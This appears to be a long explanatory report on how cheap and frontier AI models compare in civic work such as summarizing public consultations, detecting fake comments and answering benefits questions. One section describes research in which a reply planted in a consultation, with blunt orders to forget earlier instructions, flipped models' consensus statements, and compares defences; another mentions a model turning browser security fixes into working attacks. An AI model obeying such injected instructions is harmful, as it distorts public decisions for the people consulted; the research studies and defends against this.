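Some models need more tokens than others to do the same work, so AISI compared the cost of finished tasks as well as the price per token. The cost was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 saved proportionally much less, costing $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These comparisons include only tasks that both models solved every time, so they leave out the cost of paying for another model when the cheaper one fails. DeepSeek also did much worse on the simulated networks, scoring below an older and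 weaker Claude model.

### Spending more on each question

A user with a weak model can also try to make up for it by spending more computing on each question, which is called test-time compute. One way is to let the model reason at greater length before it answers. Another is to have it attempt the question many times and then choose among the attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

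$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that is right 20% of the time will produce at least one right answer in ten attempts 89% of the time. The extra attempts only help if something can pick out the right answer. A program can run code to see whether it works, and a tenant can look up a cited section of a statute, but for a persuasive letter the best check may be another model's rating, which is sometimes wrong.

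Giving a model many attempts at each problem can improve its results substantially. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an open-weight model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result by any model was then 43%. Gemma 2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold improvement that still left about 93% unsolved. In both cases, automatic tests identified the right answers. Where no such test existed, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model stopped helping after several hundred attempts.

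*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that extra computing let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time. The extra computing helped very little on the hardest problems.

The models in those experiments are weak by current standards, but newer models run into the same limit. One of AISI's simulated networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, although it could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. On the short tasks, AISI also raised the token limit from 2.5 million per attempt to 50 million per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

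METR's data help explain why extra attempts run out of value. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. One attempt per task then gives a success rate of 50%, and ten attempts with a perfect way of choosing give 67%. The formula above, with *p* at 50%, would have predicted 99.9%. More attempts do nothing for tasks that the model always fails, and they aren't needed for tasks that it always gets right. (METR made only six attempts at each task, so a few of the apparent failures might give way after a hundred.)

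A model that lags the frontier can still be good enough for some tasks. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes hadn't yet reached users, so their browsers were still vulnerable while the model worked.

### Two unequal budgets

Suppose a tenants' union can spend $10 on computing for a case and the landlord's firm can spend $1,000. One attempt at the work, including reading the file, searching the law and drafting, takes 10 million tokens. At the prices AISI used in mid-2026, an attempt costs $8.50 with Opus 4.6, $4.60 with GLM-5.2 and about 12 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The union can buy one attempt with Opus, two with GLM or 84 with DeepSeek. The landlord's firm can buy 117 with Opus.

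The union's first job is to find an arithmetic error in a long statement of charges. Suppose DeepSeek finds it in 5% of attempts and Opus in 60%. Anyone can check a suspected error with a calculator, so the union should buy the 84 cheap attempts, which together have almost a 99% chance of finding it. If nobody could recognize the right answer, the union would have to pick one of the 84 at random and would be right 5% of the time, so the single Opus attempt would be better. After a tenfold fall in prices, the 84 attempts would cost $1. The landlord's $1,000 doesn't matter here, because the statement has already gone out and the firm can't make the error harder to find.

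Next the two sides' agents negotiate a settlement. Suppose both use the same model and each doubling of the computing that a side buys adds 30 points to its skill on the Elo scale. If the landlord's budget is *B*₁, the union's is *B*₂ and a unit of computing costs *c*, the gap in skill is

$$30 \log_2 \frac{B_1/c}{B_2/c} = 30 \log_2 \frac{B_1}{B_2}$$

Cheaper computing helps the union reach a fixed standard, but in a contest like this one its chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two budgets. The landlord's budget is 100 times the union's, which is about 6.6 doublings, so the gap is 200 points and the union's agent wins about 24% of the time. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, each side gains 100 points and the union still wins 24% of the time. A grant that multiplied only the union's budget by ten would halve the gap to 100 points and raise its chance of winning to 36%.

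The 30 points are invented, and the result depends on every doubling being worth the same amount. If later doublings add less, a general fall in prices helps the poorer side, because the richer side spends its share of the saving on improvements that hardly matter. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues more broadly that diminishing returns to computing should eventually let models with small budgets approach the best ones. There is little sign of diminishing returns at the frontier yet. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, and faster than it did for models that don't reason at length before answering. But a particular skill, such as haggling over a deposit, could level off much sooner than general capability.

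The amount at stake also limits what the richer side will spend. A sensible landlord wouldn't spend $1,000 on computing to keep a $600 deposit. But a company that manages 10,000 flats can spend $1,000 once to work out how its AI agent should bargain, then use the result against every tenant, at a cost of 10 cents a flat. A tenants' union with 500 members could match that spending for $2 a member.

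## How well do small models summarize public input and group opinions?

A cheap model is good enough if its summaries are about as good as a frontier model's, because usually nobody gains when a council misreads what its residents think. Organizers can do some of the work without a language model.

### Grouping people by their votes

Pol.is is an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about an issue. The organizer writes the first statements, and participants can add their own. Taiwan used Pol.is to consult the public on regulating Uber. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Pol.is conversations, the largest of which had 33,547 participants.

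The software keeps the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) lists three steps from this table to a set of opinion groups: filling in the missing votes, reducing the table to two dimensions, and clustering the people. Suppose six residents vote on four statements about a local plan, with 1 for agree and −1 for disagree:

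| Resident | Build homes near the station | Keep building off the fields | Open a new surgery | Allow taller buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | 1 | −1 | 1 | no vote |
| Dee | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Eli | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fay | −1 | 1 | 1 | no vote |

One simple way to fill Cal's and Fay's blanks is with the average vote on that statement, which is 0. Next, a method named principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of votes that spreads the residents out most. The surgery gets no weight, because everyone agrees about it. The result is

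$$\text{position} = 0.63 \times \text{station} - 0.63 \times \text{fields} + 0.46 \times \text{taller}$$

Ana and Ben score 1.72, Cal scores 1.26, Fay scores −1.26, and Dee and Eli score −1.72. This score captures 93% of the variation in the votes. A second weighted sum captures the rest, so each resident can be plotted as a point on a flat map.

The last step is k-means clustering. The software picks a center for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. With two groups, it separates Ana, Ben and Cal from Dee, Eli and Fay. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), Pol.is tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one that separates people best.

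Pol.is then looks for statements that people in every group are likely to approve, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as group-informed consensus. The statement about the new surgery qualifies. If all 80 members of one group approve a statement and none of the 20 in another do, it has 80% approval overall but doesn't qualify, so the arithmetic alone gives a minority some protection.

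A better language model would not fix this method's faults. A seventh resident who wanted homes near the station and also wanted to protect the fields, and who passed on taller buildings, would land in the exact middle of this map, but with two groups the software would still have to put that person in one of them. A vTaiwan conversation about regulating AI produced five groups, which is the most Pol.is can report, so there may have been a sixth. Gelauff also found that participants had access to less than half of the statements, which leaves many votes to fill in. Because the software builds each grouping on the previous one, nobody can reproduce the final groups from the votes alone. Gelauff advises organizers to run their own analysis once a conversation closes.

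### Eighteen models and 3,000 opinions

Votes on short statements leave out people's reasons. A tool that summarizes those reasons has to read free text, which does require a language model.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares how well small and large models summarize opinions, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers wrote ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, and 300 Americans answered each one in their own words. Five models then wrote 750 summaries, each covering a sample of these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

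The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings. They then had 18 models write summaries, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion that had gone into it.

| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | undisclosed | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 0.617 |
| Claude Opus 4 | undisclosed | 0.614 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.609 |
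| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0.583 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 671 billion | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.550 |

Multiplying a score by 8 and subtracting 1 converts it back to the five-point scale. On that scale, GPT-5-Mini's summaries lead with about 4.0. Qwen3-32B, which fits on one good graphics card, is about a tenth of a point behind at 3.9, and Qwen3-1.7B, which would run on a phone, is about a third of a point behind at 3.7. Qwen3-0.6B scores 3.4. Larger Qwen models usually did better, but Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-8B. GPT-5-Mini's lead over GPT-5 is within the margin of error.

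The models in the table are all from 2025 or earlier. Small models have improved since then, so today's probably do at least as well.

Scores rose as the researchers gave the models more opinions to summarize, up to about 100, and then levelled off. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* treats this as a failure to make use of larger sets, though that may be too harsh.

The judge scored each summary against every opinion it was meant to summarize, so a flat score means a summary of 300 opinions served the average person about as well as a summary of 100.

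### How far to trust the judge

DeliberationJudge's scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This agreement is only moderate, which may make the summarizing models look more alike than they are. A judge that can't predict ratings well learns to score near the average, because extreme scores produce larger errors when they are wrong. The real difference between GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-0.6B could therefore be larger than 0.6 points. For the five models whose summaries people rated directly, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with people's ranking, which is decent, but five models is a very small sample.

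Large general models were worse judges than DeliberationJudge. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.20. With five worked examples, GPT-5 scored 0.37 on how well a summary represented a person's opinion, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, a much bigger model, on the same ratings, but it scored no higher than 0.29 on any of the four points.

The specialized judge's advantage may not extend beyond its ten questions. Its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work. A council that trained a small judge on planning replies couldn't assume it would work for a consultation on buses.

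### The views that summaries leave out

Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 new answers on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked respondents whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Representation scores for people who said yes were lower by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The largest gap is about the same as the difference between the best and worst models in the table.

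The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unlike the rest, such as one person's hope that tariffs would restart a conversation about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others, while the difference for people chosen at random was about 0.001. The two methods mostly picked out different people.

Each model's gap on this second measure was between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a larger model made very little difference. The instructions may explain more of the gap. The researchers asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't mention minority views. Such a summary probably should leave out unusual responses, like the one from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha. The judge may also underrate unusual opinions because it saw few of them in training, and the comparison with random people doesn't rule that out.

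Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, also see preserving minority views as the hard part of summarizing at scale, and note that such views are often scarce in the text models learn from. But a tool can search for them separately from the main themes, as one built by the UK's Department for Transport does. It looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that matter for policy.

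### Sorting replies to government consultations

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of Consult, the UK government tool that sorts replies into themes. In the test, 125 reviewers checked the tool's work on 87,738 answers before the Department for Work and Pensions decided whether to use it on replies about benefit reform. The evaluation measures agreement between Consult and the reviewers with an F1 score, which penalizes missed themes and wrongly added ones. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

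Consult scored an average of 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, and pairs of reviewers gave identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

The comparison favors Consult, though, because reviewers saw its themes first and then edited them. A reviewer differs from Consult only where that reviewer made an edit, but two reviewers can differ wherever either of them made one. If two reviewers each independently left 73% of answers unchanged, only 53% of answers would be unchanged by both, so the reviewers would tend to agree with each other less than with Consult.

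A fairer test compares the tool's themes with those people choose without seeing its answer. In an early trial that DSIT reports, Consult, running on GPT-4o, agreed with a senior adviser's themes 62% of the time. Two other advisers agreed with the senior adviser 70–73% of the time but with each other only 62% of the time, so no tool could fully match all three.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 when the tool's sorting of replies was compared with sorting people had done independently, and 0.93 when it was compared with people's corrections of the tool's output. The two tests used different consultations, so people seeing the tool's answers in the second test may explain only part of the difference. The tool also found 75% of the themes that people had identified independently. Its designers improved the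 results by having models read the replies several times in different orders, and by assigning a theme only when most of the models agreed.

These evaluations compare AI with people, not small models with large ones, but they show how little a cheaper model could save. According to Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025), Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. A model at half the price would have saved £120.

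### When the question is which option people prefer

An organizer may want to know which of several options people like best. Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026), in *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, tested small models on this task using 474 reviews of four London restaurants and 600 reviews of twelve in Madrid. They ran models with about 8 to 36 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the London reviews. Each model read each review ten times and labelled it on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers averaged the labels to rank the restaurants.

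The small models' assessments of the reviews correlated strongly with the reviewers' own star ratings. In London, the correlations were 0.75 to 0.82, and three of the five models did better than GPT-5.2, whose correlation was 0.78. In Madrid, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.87. The weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, gave unusable replies 3% of the time in London, and its assessments were much more negative than the reviewers' ratings, although the researchers had run it with far more randomness than its default setting.

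Choosing a winner was harder, mainly because the result depended on which reviewers were included. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues simulated rerunning the small models on the London reviews, the top restaurant stayed the same 86–100% of the time. When they instead redrew the reviewers at random, it stayed the same only 47–71% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 81%, but the difference is too uncertain to show that it was better. Even the star ratings, which need no interpretation, didn't produce one clear winner in either city.

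Rounding scores to the nearest label at every stage hurt the results more than using a small model did. All four London restaurants averaged out as "positive", so rounding left at most two distinct scores among them, and often only one. Keeping the decimals preserved the differences between the restaurants.

Restaurant reviews are simpler than planning objections, and the models may have seen these reviews in training. The researchers also reduced each review to a single judgment of good or bad. Still, if a council wants to know which of four building sites residents prefer, hearing from more residents will probably help more than buying a larger model, as long as the replies are genuine.

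### The Habermas Machine

A more ambitious use of AI is to write a statement that people who disagree can all accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt. Its developers built it on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and ran the experiment in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Chinchilla is several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

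Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The software counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the winner.
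5. Members write criticisms, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

The original paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), reports that its 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that they chose the AI's statement a modest 56% of the time, and that the AI was no better than people at including the minority's position. But the AI took seconds where human mediators took minutes, and groups were less divided afterwards.

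When the developers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The choice of voting rule also affects whose views the winning statement reflects. Suppose three members rank the drafts A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A. A wins under majority rule, but B wins under a rule that favors the least satisfied member, because nobody ranks it last. In the experiment, the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

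Later work suggests that a system like this doesn't need a specially trained model. Tessler and colleagues say developers could build one by prompting ordinary chatbots. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to estimate how well a statement matched each person's opinion. The estimates were closer to people's own ratings when the model had more of each person's writing.

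*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimizing for consensus may undermine people's freedom to argue. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator is.

### What a larger model would fix

Some faults, such as unusable replies, misjudged tone and missed themes, do come from using models that are too small. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 comparison by Francis and colleagues in which 20 models found between 46% and 80% of the themes that people had identified, so the choice of model can matter a lot. But on DeliberationBank, models gained most of the benefit of size by about 30 billion parameters, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' results don't show that GPT-5.2 read reviews better than the best small models.

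Upgrading also takes work. The transport department had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it changed models. Even then, its reviewers found cases where the tool misclassified the sentiment of a reply or assigned a theme with too little evidence.

The neglect of minority views looks more like a design fault than a limit of model capability, since it barely varied between models. Pol.is's limit of five groups, the damage from rounding and the choice of voting rule in the Habermas Machine also look like design faults. When Consult's evaluators checked whether the tool ranked themes correctly, they left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, so the check couldn't measure how well it handled rare ones.

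Suppose only one of 600 residents mentions that a proposed building site floods every winter. A frontier model asked for the main themes may well omit this. A small model told to list rare but important points is more likely to include it, and an officer can then check the flood records.

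## What happens when someone tries to manipulate a consultation?

Summarizing public comments is a cooperative task when commenters only want officials to understand them, but once the summary affects a decision, somebody may gain by distorting it. US federal agencies generally have to invite comments before they finalize a regulation. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) matched comments from 2016 to 2026 with the changes that agencies then made. The agencies took wording directly from 11% of the comments matched to provisions they modified, and from 26% of those matched to provisions they added. (GPT-5-mini made these judgments, and a hand check of 70 of them confirmed 80%.) A company that would lose money under a new rule therefore has a good reason to submit many comments.

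People can manipulate a consultation by inventing respondents or using real people's names without asking. A campaign can also recruit real people and give them a text to send. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports that 26% of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained wording from an industry campaign's template. Such campaigns are called astroturfing when the organizers hide their role to make the result look like a grassroots movement. Someone who expects an AI to read the replies can write one to influence the AI. The body that runs the consultation can also skew the result through its choice of questions.

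### Fake comments before and after chatbots

People don't need a language model to flood a consultation with fake comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. Arbel (2021) reports that New York's attorney general later found nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) says the marketing firms they hired earned more than $4 million, or about 50 cents a comment, but that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. On the other side, The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* describes a single college student who apparently submitted about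 7.7 million comments.

The attackers in a British case six years later were no more sophisticated. A consultation on smoking and vaping drew 118,756 responses, and officials discarded 90,835 of them as the work of bots, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). A study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), found that with the bots included, 81.3% of respondents would have opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while without them 79.6% were in favour. The bots ticked boxes and left every text box empty. Many of their responses were duplicates, sent at high frequency from a few internet addresses, and the data didn't fit the path a person filling in the form would have followed. The Guardian called them AI bots, but the study doesn't identify the technology,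 and a simple script could have produced the responses.

A more recent case in California is harder to judge. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. Such proposals usually attract a handful of comments, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Agency staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages.

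Three out of five is consistent with a true share from about 15% to 95%, and people who reply may not be typical. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. The emails may not have decided the vote, because the board had other reasons to hesitate, including a US attorney's threat to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

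*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, where critics accuse a group that received $150,000 from Chevron of using AI to fight a rule on gas water heaters. Regulators there have recommended delaying the rule.

Most proceedings probably face much less manipulation. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* examined 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings. An AI detector classified 91% as fully human and only two comments as fully AI-generated. But these proceedings covered technical subjects such as satellite licensing and mainly interested companies and trade groups, so there was little to gain from sending thousands of comments.

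### Writing for the machine that reads the replies

Small language models summarize honest opinions about as well as large ones, but a reply can also contain instructions to the model. The model receives its own instructions and the public's replies as one stream of text, so it may obey a reply that tells it to ignore the other participants, which is called prompt injection.

Gudiño-Rosero (*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, 2026) tested manipulation on opinions from the British experiment with the Habermas Machine. He used 62 policy questions, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, with three to six written opinions on each. Seven models wrote a consensus statement for each group. He then replaced one opinion with an attack and had the models write the statement again. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and he kept only the cases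 where the first statement had matched the majority's view.

When the attack favoured the policy, 58% of statements that had disagreed with it switched to agreeing, as did 79% of the ambiguous ones. Attacks against the policy were less effective, turning 35% of agreeing statements and 49% of ambiguous ones into disagreement. Blunt orders to forget earlier instructions worked better than emotional appeals, invented statistics or fake experts, because the models failed mainly by mistaking the attacker's instructions for ones they should follow.

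These figures overstate the damage somewhat. Each attack replaced a real opinion, and in a closely divided group of five, one honest change of mind could also tip the majority. The figures are also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Gudiño-Rosero tested only small or lightweight models, most with about 8 billion parameters, and no frontier model. A larger model may well be better at recognizing an order hidden in a reply.

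He did test several defences on one of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of statements whose position was wrong after an attack:

| Defence | Wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Detector, and another model reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Both of these, and the model uses a calculator to count stances | 29.6% |
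| Both of these, and training teaches the model to count stances before writing | 20.2% |

The detector deleted 99.3% of the attacks and no genuine opinions, yet nearly half the statements were still wrong. In almost all of those cases the attack never reached the model, so the model was probably just bad at working out what the majority thought. Making it count the opinions produced the biggest improvements. But the trained version also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

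A council could have a small language model label the stance in each reply separately, then have an ordinary program count the labels. An instruction hidden in one reply could then affect only that reply's label, which hardly matters among 600 respondents. Consult assigns replies to topics in roughly this way, but it first draws up a list of topics, and a hidden instruction could still distort that list.

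Participants can also mislead a system without giving it orders. Tessler and colleagues list strategic misreporting as an unsolved problem for AI mediators, and it affects much simpler methods too. Suppose five residents want a new building to have 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 storeys. The average is 5.4. If the last resident asks for 27, the average rises to 9, the height that resident wanted. The median, or middle answer, is 5 in both cases. The protection here comes from the counting rule, so a better model would add nothing.

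*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) proposes a similar method for text. It scores each source by how informatively it agrees with the others and filters out claims with weak support, so that sources don't benefit from manipulation. In a consultation, this could filter out a comment from the only resident who mentions that a site floods every winter.

### Choosing the questions

If a council asks residents which of three sites they prefer for new homes, it may never learn that most of them want a fourth. The result will then be misleading even if the tool summarizes every reply perfectly.

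Using AI to draft the questions may make this worse. Spangher and colleagues gave models proposed regulations and asked how the rules should change. Most models' answers matched those of government commenters most often, sharing up to 68% of their claims, and those of labor unions least often, sharing as little as 26%. Telling the models to answer as particular kinds of people didn't remove the skew. An official who relies on a model to anticipate objections could easily leave out the ones workers would raise. Publishing draft questions helps, as does letting participants add their own statements, which Pol.is allows.

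### Which defences need a better model?

The strongest argument for giving public bodies frontier models is that fake comments may become indistinguishable from sincere ones. The vape bots were easy to catch because they were crude. A current model could write a different, plausible story for every text box, and the attacker could send the replies from thousands of addresses over several weeks. Officials would have little evidence except the writing, and it might take a very good model to notice anything odd in it.

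This is a contest like spam filtering, in which each side adapts to the other, but the defender faces a limit that no model can overcome. If half the comments are fake, the accuracy of the best possible detector is

$$\frac{1 + d}{2}$$

where *d* is the difference between how often fake and sincere comments show the most telling pattern. If 40% of fake comments show it and 30% of sincere ones do, *d* is 0.1 and the best detector is right 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. As the attacker's model improves, *d* shrinks towards zero. The defender's model can only get better at finding whatever difference is left.

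Small differences do add up over thousands of comments. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much of a large collection of text a language model has substantially altered. The study that introduced the method estimated 6.5–16.9% for reviews of AI conference papers. A council could use such an estimate to spot a flood of machine-written comments, but not to identify which ones to remove. Paraphrasing and translation weaken detectors for individual texts, and these detectors can wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others.

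Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not separate manipulation from sincere comments, because plenty of sincere people use AI to write. A senior caseworker for a British MP says that half the emails her office receives involve AI (Сизов, 2026, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*). Arsenault and Kreps (2026) point out in *Whose voice counts?* that language models may help people without specialist knowledge take part in US rulemaking. Rejecting AI-written comments would exclude these people.

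Identity checks avoid the need to work out who or what wrote a response. For example, a council can post a one-time code to every adult resident and accept one response per code. This is proof of residence. A looser check, proof of personhood, shows only that each account belongs to a different person. A better writing model doesn't get an attacker any more codes. Suppose a fake comment costs a tenth of a cent and a detector catches 99% of them. Getting 10,000 past the detector would take a million comments, which would cost $1,000. Buying codes from 10,000 residents at $5 each would cost $50,000, and any of them could tell a journalist.

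Sending a code to the named person would stop anyone from using names without consent, as may have happened in California, but it wouldn't stop a campaign that pays or persuades people to send its template. If the council checks identity by video call, it may again need models that can outperform the manipulator's, this time to detect forged faces. Checks also put off genuine respondents, as Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos stressed in response to the vape study. Someone with no fixed address may never get the code, and a tenant who fears the landlord may not want to use it.

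Random selection makes it even harder for a campaign to get its members into a consultation. Imagine a town of 200,000 adults in which a campaign controls 500. If all 500 respond to an open consultation that receives 3,000 responses, they make up a sixth of the total. If the council instead draws 100 residents by lot, there is only a 22% chance that at least one belongs to the campaign. But people can refuse. If every campaigner accepts an invitation and only 5% of other residents do, the campaign gets about five of the 100 seats. Paying participants and following up with people who don't answer would reduce that number without requiring any AI.

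A council that has received a flood of comments can phone a random sample of the senders. About 400 answers are enough to estimate the share of fake comments to within 5 percentage points, whether 20,000 comments came in or 20 million. The California agency was right to contact senders, but it got only five answers.

What officials count also matters. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments by comparing their wording, which reduces the influence of campaigns that use a template. An AI that rewrites every letter can get around this. Officials can instead count verified people to measure a proposal's popularity, and consider each distinct argument once to judge whether the proposal is sound. An attacker then gains much less from sending another 10,000 versions of the same argument. A fairly modest model can help sort the arguments.

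Publishing the method lets outsiders check that officials haven't thrown out genuine critics. The number of responses alone doesn't show whether they are genuine. When the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman dismissed the opponents in an EU consultation on tobacco and vape taxes as corporate sock puppets, a writer in The Critic replied that taxes affecting tens of millions of people could draw 18,480 responses without a conspiracy. Maani and Gilmore couldn't verify the British bot count because the health department gave them the content of the responses but withheld the metadata. The department hasn't disclosed its detection methods either. But there is a reason to keep a detector secret. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study a published one until they find a way past it. A council that relies on codes sent by post or a random draw can publish all its rules, because knowing them doesn't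 give an attacker a code or a place in the draw.

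## How reliable is AI help with benefits and government services?

Answering questions about benefits is usually a cooperative task, but it may still require a highly capable AI, because people ask about rules they don't know and often can't recognize a wrong answer.

### One question about food assistance

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models answer questions about SNAP, the US food assistance program once known as food stamps. Its sample question is how long someone in Missouri who has just lost eligibility can spend the money left on their card. A tool has to find the current rule, apply it to the person, say what it couldn't establish and cite its sources.

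The rule is hard to find because federal law gives states two options. A state can remove money once the person hasn't used the account for 274 days, so even a $1 purchase restarts the count. Or it can remove each deposit after 274 days, however often the person uses the card. Missouri uses the second option, but it doesn't publish its choice and keeps its policy memos behind a password. The model in Vals AI's example found both options but couldn't find which one Missouri uses, and a stronger model couldn't have read the memos either.

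Chatbots also sometimes present old policies as current, or the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes both errors in answers from leading chatbots, which were asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks.

Next the tool has to apply the rule. The model correctly calculated that money deposited on 10 May 2026 would reach its limit on 8 February 2027 under the stricter option. Mistakes are more likely when the answer depends on the person. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who wants to deduct the cost of travelling to medical appointments from their income. Only older and disabled clients can do this, so a tool that doesn't ask about age and disability may give the wrong answer.

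The model handled the missing information well. It wrote that it couldn't confirm which option Missouri used, and advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both options. It also drafted a question for the user to ask the state, cited the federal memo that sets out the options, and disclosed that it took a helpline's opening hours from a directory. But its replies were extremely long, and someone in a hurry could easily miss the warning.

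### Two tests that disagree about model size

For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers based on pages from GOV.UK, the UK government's website. The questions imitate the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. The researchers tested 11 models on a third of the questions, except for OpenAI's ChatGPT models, which they tested on a sample of 500. The models couldn't search the web or ask clarifying questions.

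To score an answer, the researchers' software breaks both it and the reference answer into single claims. The score is a version of the F1 score used to evaluate Consult. If the reference answer contains *K* claims and the model makes *n*, of which the reference answer supports *s*, it equals

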